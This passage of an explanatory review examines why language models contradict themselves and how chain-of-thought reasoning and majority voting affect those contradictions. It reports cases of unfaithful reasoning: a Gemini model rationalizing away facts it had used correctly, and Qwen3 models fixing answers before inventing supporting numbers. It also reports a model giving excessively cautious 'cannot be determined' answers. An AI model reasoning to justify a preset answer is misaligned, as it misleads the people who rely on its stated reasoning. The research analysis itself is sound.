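# When reasoning reduces a language model's contradictions: evidence about stored knowledge and performance limits

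## What is in dispute when a model stops contradicting itself after reasoning?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give answers that cannot both be true. Suppose someone asks a model "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and then, in a fresh conversation, "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?" If the model has to answer at once, it replies "yes" both times. If it can reason in writing first, it writes that the Danube is about 2,850 kilometres long and the Rhine about 1,230, and it answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. The only difference is the text the model wrote before answering, since nobody retrained it or gave it new information between the two trials.

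Researchers explain this change in two ways. Perhaps the model already knew which river is longer, but having to answer immediately kept it from using that knowledge. Or perhaps it had no answer until it worked one out. The replies alone can't show which explanation is right, because both fit a model that fails when it must answer immediately and succeeds when it can reason first.

Two answers from one model contradict each other when they cannot both be true. They may be answers to the same question asked twice or to two logically linked questions, such as the two about the rivers. A model is consistent when it gives compatible answers across repeated samples, rewordings and logically linked questions. A consistent model can still be wrong, for example if it always says the Rhine is longer than the Danube.

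### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that during training, the correct token replaces a wrong prediction before the next step. In use, no correct token is supplied, so the model continues from its own output. If it mistakenly starts a reply with "yes", that "yes" stays in the text and the model uses it to compute every later token.

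A language model usually picks its next token by sampling, which means drawing one at random in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likelier tokens. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*<sub>i</sub>, its probability at temperature *T* is exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. If a model puts 70% on "yes" and 30% on "no" at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "yes" to about 84%, and raising it to 2 reduces "yes" to about 60%. At temperatures near zero, the model answers "yes" almost every time.

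Some contradictions come from this randomness. The 70/30 model, asked the same question twice at temperature 1, gives two different answers 42% of the time. Others are not due to chance. If a model puts 90% on "yes" whichever river the question names first, the wording is influencing its answer, and lowering the temperature only makes it more likely to say "yes" both times.

This difference matters for majority voting, a popular remedy in which software samples many chains of thought for one question and returns the most common final answer. The method was introduced in 2022 as "self-consistency", an unfortunate name because it never checks the answer to one question against the answer to another. If most samples end in "yes" for each of the river questions, the vote returns "yes" to both, and these answers contradict each other just as two single samples would.

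A chain of thought is the text that a model writes between the question and its final answer. Without one, the model must get from the question to "yes" or "no" in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Each intermediate token adds another pass, and the model can read what it has already written. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of grade-school word problems, such as how many cookies each of 16 people gets from four trays of two dozen. GPT-3, a leading model of its day with 175 billion parameters, solved only about 15% of one standard set of such problems, and making models larger did not fix this. Getting them to write out intermediate steps improved their results greatly. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, cite proofs that transformers, the type of network these models use, cannot solve many sequential problems in one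 pass, and that each additional step of writing extends what they can compute.

At first, users had to ask for the reasoning steps. Developers then began to train what are now called reasoning models, which learn, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering, without being asked. In one common form of this training, the model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, an automatic checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the right ones.

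Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used three hybrid reasoning models, in which a control token or an instruction turns the chain of thought on or off. Each model's learned parameters are identical in both modes, so a difference in its answers cannot come from a difference in what it has learned. Comparing two different models would mix up what each has learned with how each uses it.

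### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a related problem before language models existed, because what people say is an imperfect guide to what they know. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. Limited memory, distraction and slips can make performance differ from competence. One of the book's example sentences begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", and most readers lose track of who did what before they reach the main verb. Yet the phrase is grammatical, and a reader with pencil and paper can work out that the students recognized the boy and the boy pointed out the man.

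In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines, describing it as the difference between what a system knows and what it does. An English speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows how to conjugate the verb, whereas someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the necessary knowledge.

Telling these situations apart takes an experiment, and Firestone describes two from psychology that had opposite results. Babies might drop their toys because they do not expect things to fall, or because they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed infants puppet shows that required no handling of objects, and the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. In the other experiment, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky,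 because chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. In both studies, the researchers removed a suspected constraint without changing the underlying knowledge, to see whether the missing behaviour would appear.

A model can also perform well without competence. Millière and Rathkopf compare a student who passes an exam by cheating with a knowledgeable student who fails out of anxiety. Language models provide examples of both. A model that says "yes" to every comparison gets the Danube question right without knowing anything about rivers. Failure despite competence occurs in tests of grammar. When researchers ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, it often does worse than when they compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. The model tracks the grammar,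 but having to give an explicit verdict makes the task harder.

Millière and Rathkopf also offer a definition of competence that avoids the word "knowledge", which some readers would reserve for people. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This is looser than Firestone's definition. A model that derives a correct answer from scratch, given enough room, is competent whether or not it already knew the answer. Competence therefore has to cover both stored knowledge and the ability to work something out, and the dispute about reasoning is over which of them a given improvement reveals.

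### Two accounts and a mixed case

According to the bottleneck account, extra computation removes an obstacle to using knowledge that the model already has. Millière and Rathkopf refer to "test-time computational bottlenecks", meaning limits on how much a model can compute while answering. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) attribute wrong answers to factual questions either to an empty shelf, meaning the model never stored the fact, or to a lost key, meaning it stored the fact but can't retrieve it. They call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one in which it probably appeared during training, even if the model can't answer an ordinary question about it. When a model answers questions about an encoded fact correctly only with thinking on, they call this recall with thinking, which is the clearest example of what the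 bottleneck account describes.

According to the construction account, reasoning produces an answer that the model had not stored. Calderon and colleagues have a category for this too, inference without encoding, in which the model gets a fact right with thinking on although their tests found no sign that the model had stored it. They caution that the model may have inferred the answer from other facts, made an educated guess, or stored the fact without the tests detecting it.

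The accounts are hard to separate because pencil and paper can help in two different ways. With Chomsky's tangled phrase, paper helps a reader apply a grammar they already have. A student who multiplies 3,487 by 629 also needs paper to apply a method they already have, but the product was not stored anywhere until the student wrote it down. An observer who sees only that people fail without paper and succeed with it cannot tell the two cases apart.

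The same ambiguity affects one of Millière and Rathkopf's best illustrations, an experimental model that reasons by repeating an internal computation, without writing anything. The model has to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars and had to buy larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions it favours "jars", and after more it favours "glow sticks". They conclude that the competence was latent and that a shortage of computation had hidden it. That seems right about the ability to interpret such sentences, but it gives no reason to think that the answer to this particular sentence was already stored, and it would be odd if it were. Someone can accept both that too little computation limited the ability and that the model constructed the answer as it ran, so the two accounts compete only when both are about the ability or both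 are about the answer.

Answering the river questions by reasoning involves both. The model has to retrieve two lengths, which were probably in its training data, and then compare them, though the training data may never have included that comparison. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran essentially this experiment in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They asked ten open-weight models to compare pairs of items on ten numerical attributes, including the lengths of 999 rivers. Each pair came in six wordings, three asking for the larger item and three for the smaller, and each wording came in both orders of mention. They also asked the models for the numbers themselves. They argue that most of the pairs never appear side by side on the web, so memorized comparisons should play almost no part.

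The models often gave usable numbers when asked directly but did not follow them when comparing items. Every model tested would have made considerably more correct comparisons by following those numbers. The order in which the items were mentioned influenced the choice most. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. To a lesser extent, the models also tended to choose the better-known item.

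Lehmann and colleagues then let the Qwen3 models reason before answering. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points on average, and agreement with the models' own numbers rose by nearly as much. These gains partly fit the mixed case. But if answering too quickly had been the only obstacle, a model that could write down two numbers and compare them should have agreed with its own numbers almost every time, and the Qwen3 models fell well short of that. A sample of the chains of thought suggested why. In some, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. In others, it retrieved different numbers from those it had given when asked directly, or skipped the comparison. A cap of 1,024 tokens cut others off. These models are small by current standards, and the gap may be narrower in large ones.

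Real cases are less tidy than the invented example at the start, because contradictions can survive reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found some that reasoning seemed to sustain. They gave 15 leading models of the time thousands of paired comparisons, one the reverse of the other, and told the models to think step by step. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 samples, reasoning correctly from the two hemispheres. It also answered "no" to the reversed question in 126 of 200 samples. In the example they print, it no longer mentioned the hemispheres and argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The model plainly had the geographical information it needed, but its reasoning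 in that example was an excuse for not using it.

The accounts make different predictions, so experiments can help distinguish them. If the cause is a bottleneck, the model should answer some versions of the question correctly even with thinking off, for example when the question follows the wording of the training text or offers the right answer among several choices. Thinking should also help with questions that only require recalling one fact. If the model constructs the answer by reasoning, no version of the question should produce it with thinking off, and the benefit of reasoning should depend on the intermediate steps, so that corrupting one spoils the result. In the mixed case, the model should be able to give the river lengths with thinking off, but the comparison should depend on bringing them together.

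### What hangs on the difference

The question matters partly for practical reasons. Calderon and colleagues point out that an ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't reach, although the remedies differ. Missing facts call for more training data or a larger model, while stored facts call for better ways of drawing on them, and more data of the same kind may do little to help.

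The philosophical question is whether it makes sense to say that a model believes anything. Contradictions are one of the most natural reasons to doubt it. If someone sincerely said that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and a minute later that the Rhine is longer, a listener would be unsure what, if anything, that person thought about the two rivers. But a listener who hears someone say "swimmed" does not conclude that the speaker doesn't know English. If a model's contradictions are performance errors of the same sort, they are weaker evidence against crediting the model with beliefs.

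Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that a model contradicts itself despite having accurate stored knowledge. Yetman asks whether models work by representation, that is, by internal states that stand in for features of the world and guide behaviour, or merely look up memorized patterns. In one example, a traveller who lines up a map of Toronto with a compass finds the way, while one who holds the same map upside down consistently gets lost. A system can therefore fail persistently because it uses an accurate stored representation badly. Yetman leaves open whether such representations amount to beliefs, and a model's failures can be excused this way only if the model has an accurate representation.

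If a model had nothing stored on a question, its two hasty answers were closer to guesses than to slips. The compatible answers it gives after reasoning cannot show that it had a view beforehand, though they may show that it has one now. In the river example, the two "yes" answers are weak evidence against crediting the model with a belief about each river's length, provided that it can state the lengths when asked. Whether it also believed that the Danube is longer before comparing them depends on whether a belief must be stored or can be something the believer could readily work out, and theories of belief disagree about that.

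## What does a majority vote over many samples do to contradictions?

Reasoning uses extra computation within a single answer, while majority voting uses it to sample many separate answers to the same question. Voting can make contradictions more or less frequent, depending on which answer the model favours for each question on its own.

### The method and its first results

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They put a few worked examples before the question so that the model writes out its reasoning. They then sample multiple chains of thought, extract the final answer from each, and count the answers. If *m* chains end in the answers *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>m</sub>, the vote returns the answer *a* with the largest value of Σ 1(*a*<sub>i</sub> = *a*), where 1(*a*<sub>i</sub> = *a*) is 1 if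 chain *i* ended in *a* and 0 otherwise. Only the final answers are counted, so two chains that reach "yes" by incompatible arguments are two votes for "yes".

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, was more accurate with a majority vote over 40 sampled chains of reasoning per question than with a single chain written by always choosing the likeliest next token. Its accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions each require several facts. UL2, a much smaller model, barely improved on a task about coin flips, from 50.4% to 50.5%.

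One StrategyQA question asks whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. PaLM's single chain stated that it is and answered "yes". Two of the sampled chains answered "no". One named Albany, New York as the largest, and the other compared populations of about 88,000 and 95,000, which were slightly inaccurate but in the right order.

Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because correct chains of reasoning should reach the same answer, while mistaken ones should reach different answers. When the wrong votes in a word problem are split this way, the right answer can win with well under half of the votes. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, which gets all the wrong votes, so the right answer needs more than half.

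### One yes/no question

Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability *p* each time, and the software takes an odd number *n* of independent samples so that there are no ties. The vote returns that answer if more than half of the samples contain it. The probability is

*P*<sub>n</sub> = Σ *C*(*n*, *j*) *p*<sup>j</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>n−j</sup>,

where *j* runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and *C*(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* samples out of *n*. With *p* = 0.6 and five samples, the chance of exactly three votes for the answer is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 0.346. Four votes have a chance of 0.259 and five a chance of 0.078, which makes 0.68 in total. With 25 samples the total is 0.85.

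By the same calculation, voting lowers accuracy when the model gives the correct answer less than half the time. If the probability of a correct answer is 0.4, a vote of 25 samples returns it only 15% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) identifies this as Condorcet's jury theorem. As a group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if each member is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. With more than two possible answers, the threshold is no longer one half. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the vote then converges on whichever answer the model gives most often, even if that answer has a small share of the samples.

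Both effects appear in practice. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether the work of coding agents met each item on a checklist. The model was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the items. On those items, single verdicts were correct 10.5% of the time and majority votes of five were correct 4.4% of the time. The decline is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers used the same nine runs to select the difficult items and to calculate the votes.

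Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found the same pattern on 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because the gains on some questions tended to be larger than the losses on others.

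### Two linked questions

Contradictions depend on how the votes on two questions combine. In the river example, a model can imply that the Danube is longer by answering "yes" to "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" or "no" to the reversed question. These two answers have probabilities *p* and *q*. The model contradicts itself when only one of its answers implies that the Danube is longer, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

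If *p* and *q* are both 0.6, single samples contradict each other 48% of the time. Voting makes each answer more likely to favour the Danube, so contradictions become rarer. But if the model says "yes" with probability 0.6 whichever river comes first, then *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.4, and single samples contradict each other 52% of the time. Voting then makes "yes" more likely in both orders, so contradictions become more frequent.

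| Samples per question | Chance that the vote returns an answer with *p* = 0.6 | Contradictions if both questions favour the Danube | Contradictions if both questions favour "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The two models are almost impossible to tell apart from single samples. With a majority vote over 101 samples per question, one model hardly ever contradicts itself, while the other almost always does.

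This follows from writing *p* = ½ + *a* and *q* = ½ + *b*, which makes the contradiction rate ½ − 2*ab*. Voting moves *p* and *q* further from one half but never across it, so *a* and *b* grow in size and keep their signs. The rate therefore falls towards zero if *a* and *b* have the same sign and rises towards one if their signs differ.

When the same question is asked twice, *a* and *b* are equal, so their product cannot be negative and voting can only reduce contradictions between the two answers. The 70/30 model described earlier gives two different answers 42% of the time, and taking a five-sample vote each time would reduce that to 27%. A researcher who measures consistency only by repeating questions will therefore see voting help, even if it makes the model's answers to linked questions conflict more often.

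A majority vote can make contradictions more frequent, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro show. The model answered "no" in 99% of samples for one question and 63% for its reverse, so single answers to the two questions contradict each other about 63% of the time. Taking a majority vote over 25 samples for each question would raise this to about 91%.

Voting thus removes random contradictions and makes systematic ones more frequent, so it is useful for telling them apart. If a contradiction disappears as the number of samples grows, the model already favoured compatible answers, and chance was producing the conflict. If it becomes more frequent, something about the questions is leading the model to favour incompatible answers. The test needs many samples when a preference is weak, since an answer that the model gives with probability 0.52 still loses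 about 42% of 25-sample votes. It also doesn't measure whether the answers are true. Voting makes a model that favours the Rhine on both questions more consistent, but also more reliably wrong.

### Voting with reasoning models

Reasoning changes the distribution of answers that the vote counts. Althoubi (2026, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*) tested two Qwen3 models (8 and 32 billion parameters) with thinking on and off. Each model answered 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge eight times in each mode. For every problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers picked at random were the same.

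That probability was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The difference persisted in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could make on problems where both modes failed at least twice. This restriction matters because a model with thinking on fails only on harder problems, which might tend to produce one particular mistake, and that could have explained part of the difference.

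Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 37% to 14%. These two changes roughly cancelled out in their effect on how much voting helped, relative to the room for improvement. On MATH-500, across eight model settings including the four Qwen3 ones, voting over eight samples added 1.1 percentage points with reasoning and 3.5 without it. But the models that reasoned had much less room to improve, and both groups gained about a quarter of the improvement available to them.

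In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 samples from each of three small open reasoning models on 150 recent contest problems. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among those samples could have helped. The trend in stronger models is similar. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that newer models' gains from voting level off after a few samples and sometimes shrink with more.

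The more important result for contradictions is that reasoning makes wrong answers agree. Wang and colleagues found that in older models, agreement between samples correlated with accuracy, and they suggested using it as a sign of confidence. Agreement is still a useful sign on average, but a model with thinking on can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, and someone who only counts disagreements would see that as an improvement.

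### Voting across different wordings

All these votes use samples from a single wording of the prompt. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of models that control robots, explains that averaging *K* samples of one prompt shrinks the part of the squared error that comes from sampling in proportion to 1/*K*, but leaves the prompt's bias unchanged. Pooling samples from several prompts combines each prompt's own bias, and these biases may or may not cancel.

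In the river example, pooling samples from both wordings can cancel out a habit of saying "yes". Suppose a model says "yes" 90% of the time when the question names the Danube first and 70% of the time when it names the Rhine first. Separate majority votes return "yes" to both, which is a contradiction. If each answer is counted as a vote for a river, the Danube gets 90% of the votes under the first wording and 30% under the second. An equal number of samples from each wording therefore favours the Danube by 60% to 40%, a preference that the habit of saying "yes" had hidden. If the model said "yes" 60% of the time to both wordings, the pooled vote would split evenly and show no preference.

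The contradiction between the two answers also disappears, but only because the software now applies one verdict to both questions. The answers would agree even if the model had no preference.

In *Finding the Cracks*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of vote on Llama-3.1-8B as baselines for their more elaborate method. One vote used 48 sampled answers to the original question, and the other used 10 sampled answers to each of four paraphrases. Voting across paraphrases did better on all five test sets despite using fewer samples, with accuracy of 83.6% against 80.6% on GSM8K and 40.6% against 37.8% on MATH-500.

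That fits the idea that different wordings cancel some of each other's bias, but a simpler explanation could be that the paraphrases were easier to solve. Shi and colleagues refined the instruction for writing paraphrases by keeping versions that raised the model's success rate. A fairer comparison would also take 40 samples from each paraphrase alone and check whether the pooled vote beats the vote from the best single paraphrase.

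A more basic problem with paraphrases is that they may change the question. One example in Shi and colleagues' prompt concerns a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, or three bolts in total. A sample paraphrase changes the white to one and a half times as much as the blue, which makes the total five. In the robot study, one of the researchers checked 240 paraphrases that an automated judge had approved and found that 78 changed the task. A model that gives different answers to different questions hasn't contradicted itself, and a vote that forces the answers to match may replace a correct one with an error.

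### What a stable answer shows about storage

A stable most-common answer shows which answer a model tends to give to a particular wording, but not how the model arrives at it. A model that multiplies 3,487 by 629 correctly in most of its reasoning chains will return 2,193,323 in nearly every large vote, although the product may never have been stored. A model that answers "yes" to every comparison will also have a stable most-common answer.

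The Albany question is more suggestive of stored knowledge. PaLM's sampled chains named the larger city and gave two approximate populations, which most likely came from training because neither the question nor the vote supplied them. The vote only selected "no", and the chains would have been the same evidence of storage if "no" had lost.

Votes with thinking off are more informative. If the most common direct answer is correct, the model did not need a written chain of reasoning to produce it, and its wrong answers on single samples were random variation. The vote does not show whether the model recalled the answer or computed it in one pass. If the correct answer becomes the most common one only with thinking on, the vote alone cannot show whether the model used the chains to recall it or to work it out.

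A majority vote also hides how much probability a model gives its answer. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, examined what underlies consistent answers from OpenAI models of that period, using number sequences with more than one valid continuation. After 7, 11, 15, for example, the next number could be 19 if the rule is to add four, or 15 again under a rule that works on binary digits. The researchers asked for the next number and the rule in separate conversations, then checked whether the two answers agreed. The models gave their most likely answer each time, with no random sampling.

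GPT-4's answers were consistent with each other 82% of the time, compared with 15% if it had picked among valid answers at random. For text-davinci-003, an older model, the figures were 67% and 8.5%. The researchers could see token probabilities only for text-davinci-003. It usually gave the valid continuations it had not chosen higher probabilities than any invalid one, and the researchers concluded that even a highly consistent model computes several possible answers.

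They describe the weight on these alternatives as significant, but it was often tiny. The median log-probability of a valid continuation that the model did not choose was about −13.8, or about one in a million, compared with one in a billion for invalid ones. Sampling would almost never have produced such an answer. The result was also much weaker for rules than for numbers. Valid alternative rules passed the test at most 30% of the time. So the experiment shows that a consistent model can keep track of an incompatible answer, but not that the model was close to giving that answer.

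### Averaging one person's guesses

People's answers also vary when they are asked the same question twice. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked volunteers eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess alone. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 471 students in *Measuring the crowd within again* and confirmed this. The mean squared error was 589 for first guesses, 615 for second guesses and 541 for their average. Vul and Pashler had also found a larger benefit when three weeks passed between the guesses, but the replication's evidence for this was mixed.

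These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the error was scatter. If each person's guesses varied independently around a fixed bias, averaging two of them would remove half of the scatter. Averaging removed 61 points from a typical single-guess error of 602, which implies that scatter made up about 122 points, or a fifth of the total. Averaging more guesses from the same person would not reduce the other four fifths. The guesses were only roughly independent, since people remember their first guess and the experimenters had asked them for a different one.

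*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), a study of face matching, offers a closer parallel with yes/no votes. Participants judged three times whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Combining one participant's three ratings improved performance, but combining ratings from different people improved it more. Different people make different mistakes, much as different wordings of a question can shift a model's answers in different directions. Combining answers helps little when they barely vary. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021) found that after people practiced estimating the number of stars on a screen and received feedback, their repeated estimates were so similar that averaging them no longer helped.

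The human results suggest that one answer can be a poor guide to what a model can draw on, and that some of a model's inconsistency can be noise around a steadier tendency. They don't show that the better answer was stored. For example, someone might guess that 20% of the world's airports are in the United States and, three weeks later, guess 45%. The average, 32.5%, is close to the correct figure in the replication, 32.3%, but that person did not have the correct figure in mind either time.

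## Do models that reason contradict themselves less?

A majority vote can't remove a contradiction between the answers a model gives most often, but reasoning might, by changing those answers. Researchers test this by comparing how often the same model contradicts itself with reasoning turned on and with it turned off.

Before reasoning models were common, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, tested versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 for compositional consistency. A model is compositionally consistent if its final answer stays the same when its own answer to a sub-step replaces that sub-step in the problem. For example, a model that gives 42 for 6 × 7 should give the same answer to 17 + (6 × 7) as to 17 + 42. The models did poorly at this and at predicting what they would output in a different context. Writing out the sub-steps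 first ought to prevent many compositional failures.

### Logically equivalent questions

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces CRTBench, a set of 350 question families. Each family has a base question and four rewordings, most of them made by a specific logical operation such as double negation. The model must answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct, which is stricter than requiring that they don't conflict.

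In one family, the base question asks whether it is true that cats are mammals, and the answer is yes. A second version asks, "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" The negations cancel out, so the answer is still yes. A third version adds another negation, which changes the answer to no. The last two ask whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, and whether the original statement is accurate. Both answers are yes. A model that answers "yes" to the base question and "no" to the double negation has contradicted itself, but a missing fact about cats is unlikely to be the reason.

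With reasoning effort set to none, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of families. High reasoning effort raised the share of fully correct families to 85.4%. Consistency improved most on contrapositives, from 72.4% to 94.5%. A contrapositive turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

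The larger GPT-5.4 got 86.6% of families entirely right at both settings, but its results changed greatly within the seven categories, which have 50 families each.

| Category | Families entirely right, no reasoning effort | Families entirely right, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Propositional logic ("if", "and", "or") | 86% | 100% |
| Conditional fallacies (it is a mammal, so it must be a dog) | 84% | 98% |
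| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| Negating "and" and "or" (De Morgan's laws) | 100% | 100% |
| Inferences with several steps | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some", "none") | 92% | 20% |

Reasoning gained 36 families across the first three categories and lost 36 in the last. With effort set to none, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions. With high effort, it gave that answer 119 times. All 119 were wrong according to the answer key, and they were its only errors on these questions.

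Gu and Chen attribute the losses to excessive caution, but the model may also have interpreted the words more strictly. In everyday English, "all the cups are blue" implies that some cups are blue. In modern formal logic it doesn't, because the sentence is true even if there are no cups. This explanation is only a guess, since the examples that Gu and Chen print include no quantifier question, but thinking does affect how models interpret such words. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that thinking made 30 of 40 open models interpret "some", "or" or both more literally. Someone who hears that some students passed usually assumes that others failed. Qwen3-4B made that kind of assumption about "some" 37 percentage points less often with thinking on. A model's answer can therefore change because it interprets the question differently.

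The same thing could explain part of the gain on nested negation. English speakers ask "Is it not the case that…?" when they expect a yes, and a model that reads a doubly negated question this way will answer "no".

A stricter interpretation would not account for the quantifier contradictions, because GPT-5.4 didn't apply it consistently. It answered "cannot be determined" to 38 of the 50 double negations and 24 of the 50 base questions, but to only 5 of the contrapositives, so at most 5 families could have received that answer to all five questions. In at least 35 of the 40 failed families, the model gave a definite answer to one question and "cannot be determined" to another. Without reasoning, only 4 quantifier families failed.

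### Paraphrases

Logical rewordings can make a question harder, but ordinary paraphrases should change its difficulty less. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four test sets, then used automatic checks to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. They turned off random sampling, so differences between answers had to come from the wording. They graded each answer as correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, not attempted, then counted how often the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the paraphrases.

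The experiment tested six sizes of Qwen3, with and without long chains of thought. It used four question sets: SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts; TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions; and two sets of mathematics questions.

| Qwen3 size (billions of parameters) | SimpleQA, thinking off → on | TruthfulQA, off → on | GSM8K, off → on | MATH-500, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.1% → 28.4% | 21.9% → 20.0% | 17.7% → 12.5% | 23.3% → 11.5% |
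| 1.7 | 21.8% → 13.7% | 23.1% → 17.7% | 11.4% → 7.2% | 11.9% → 1.6% |
| 4 | 20.3% → 18.8% | 19.0% → 10.9% | 5.7% → 3.8% | 7.3% → 3.0% |
| 8 | 16.3% → 20.2% | 15.7% → 8.0% | 4.8% → 2.8% | 8.4% → 2.2% |
| 14 | 16.3% → 19.2% | 11.7% → 9.9% | 3.3% → 3.1% | 5.6% → 2.9% |
| 32 | 15.0% → 20.5% | 13.7% → 9.5% | 4.1% → 3.1% | 6.2% → 2.1% |

With thinking on, mismatches became rarer at every model size on TruthfulQA and both mathematics sets, but more common at four of the six sizes on SimpleQA. The largest model answered only about 4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in either mode, so it had few correct answers to repeat across different wordings. It declined to answer 46% of the questions in their original wording with thinking on, up from 28% with it off. Giving a wrong answer to one wording and declining another counts as a mismatch, although it isn't a contradiction. The SimpleQA figures therefore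 show neither that thinking caused more contradictions nor that it prevented any.

For the mathematics questions, Faghih and colleagues also compared the numerical answers, which is a more direct measure of contradiction. With thinking on, the chance that two wordings of a MATH-500 problem received different answers fell from 31% to 10% for the smallest model and from 8% to 2% for the largest. On GSM8K, it fell from 42% to 22% for the smallest model but stayed at 8% or 9% for the four largest. Faulty paraphrases may explain part of the remaining disagreement, since human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases they examined.

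The TruthfulQA results also suggest that much of the gain from thinking came on questions the 8-billion-parameter model could already answer in some wordings, as the bottleneck account predicts. With thinking off, the model answered at least one wording correctly for 68% of questions, but every wording correctly for only 32%. With thinking on, these figures were 80% and 62%. The share of questions it got right in every wording rose by 30 points, while the share it got right in at least one rose by only 11.

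Part of the difference could come from which questions remained, since the thinking-off figures cover 382 questions and the thinking-on figures only 262. Faghih and colleagues also treat one correct answer as strong evidence of knowledge, because they consider a model unlikely to guess a free-form answer. But many TruthfulQA questions are about whether a popular belief is true, which makes a lucky answer more likely.

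### Repeated runs

Reasoning can make a model more accurate without making it contradict itself less when the same question is repeated. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 brainteasers meant to be easy for people. In one, someone who must take a boat to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore asks whether to walk or sail. Tang recorded each model's overall accuracy and the share of questions it answered correctly in every run.

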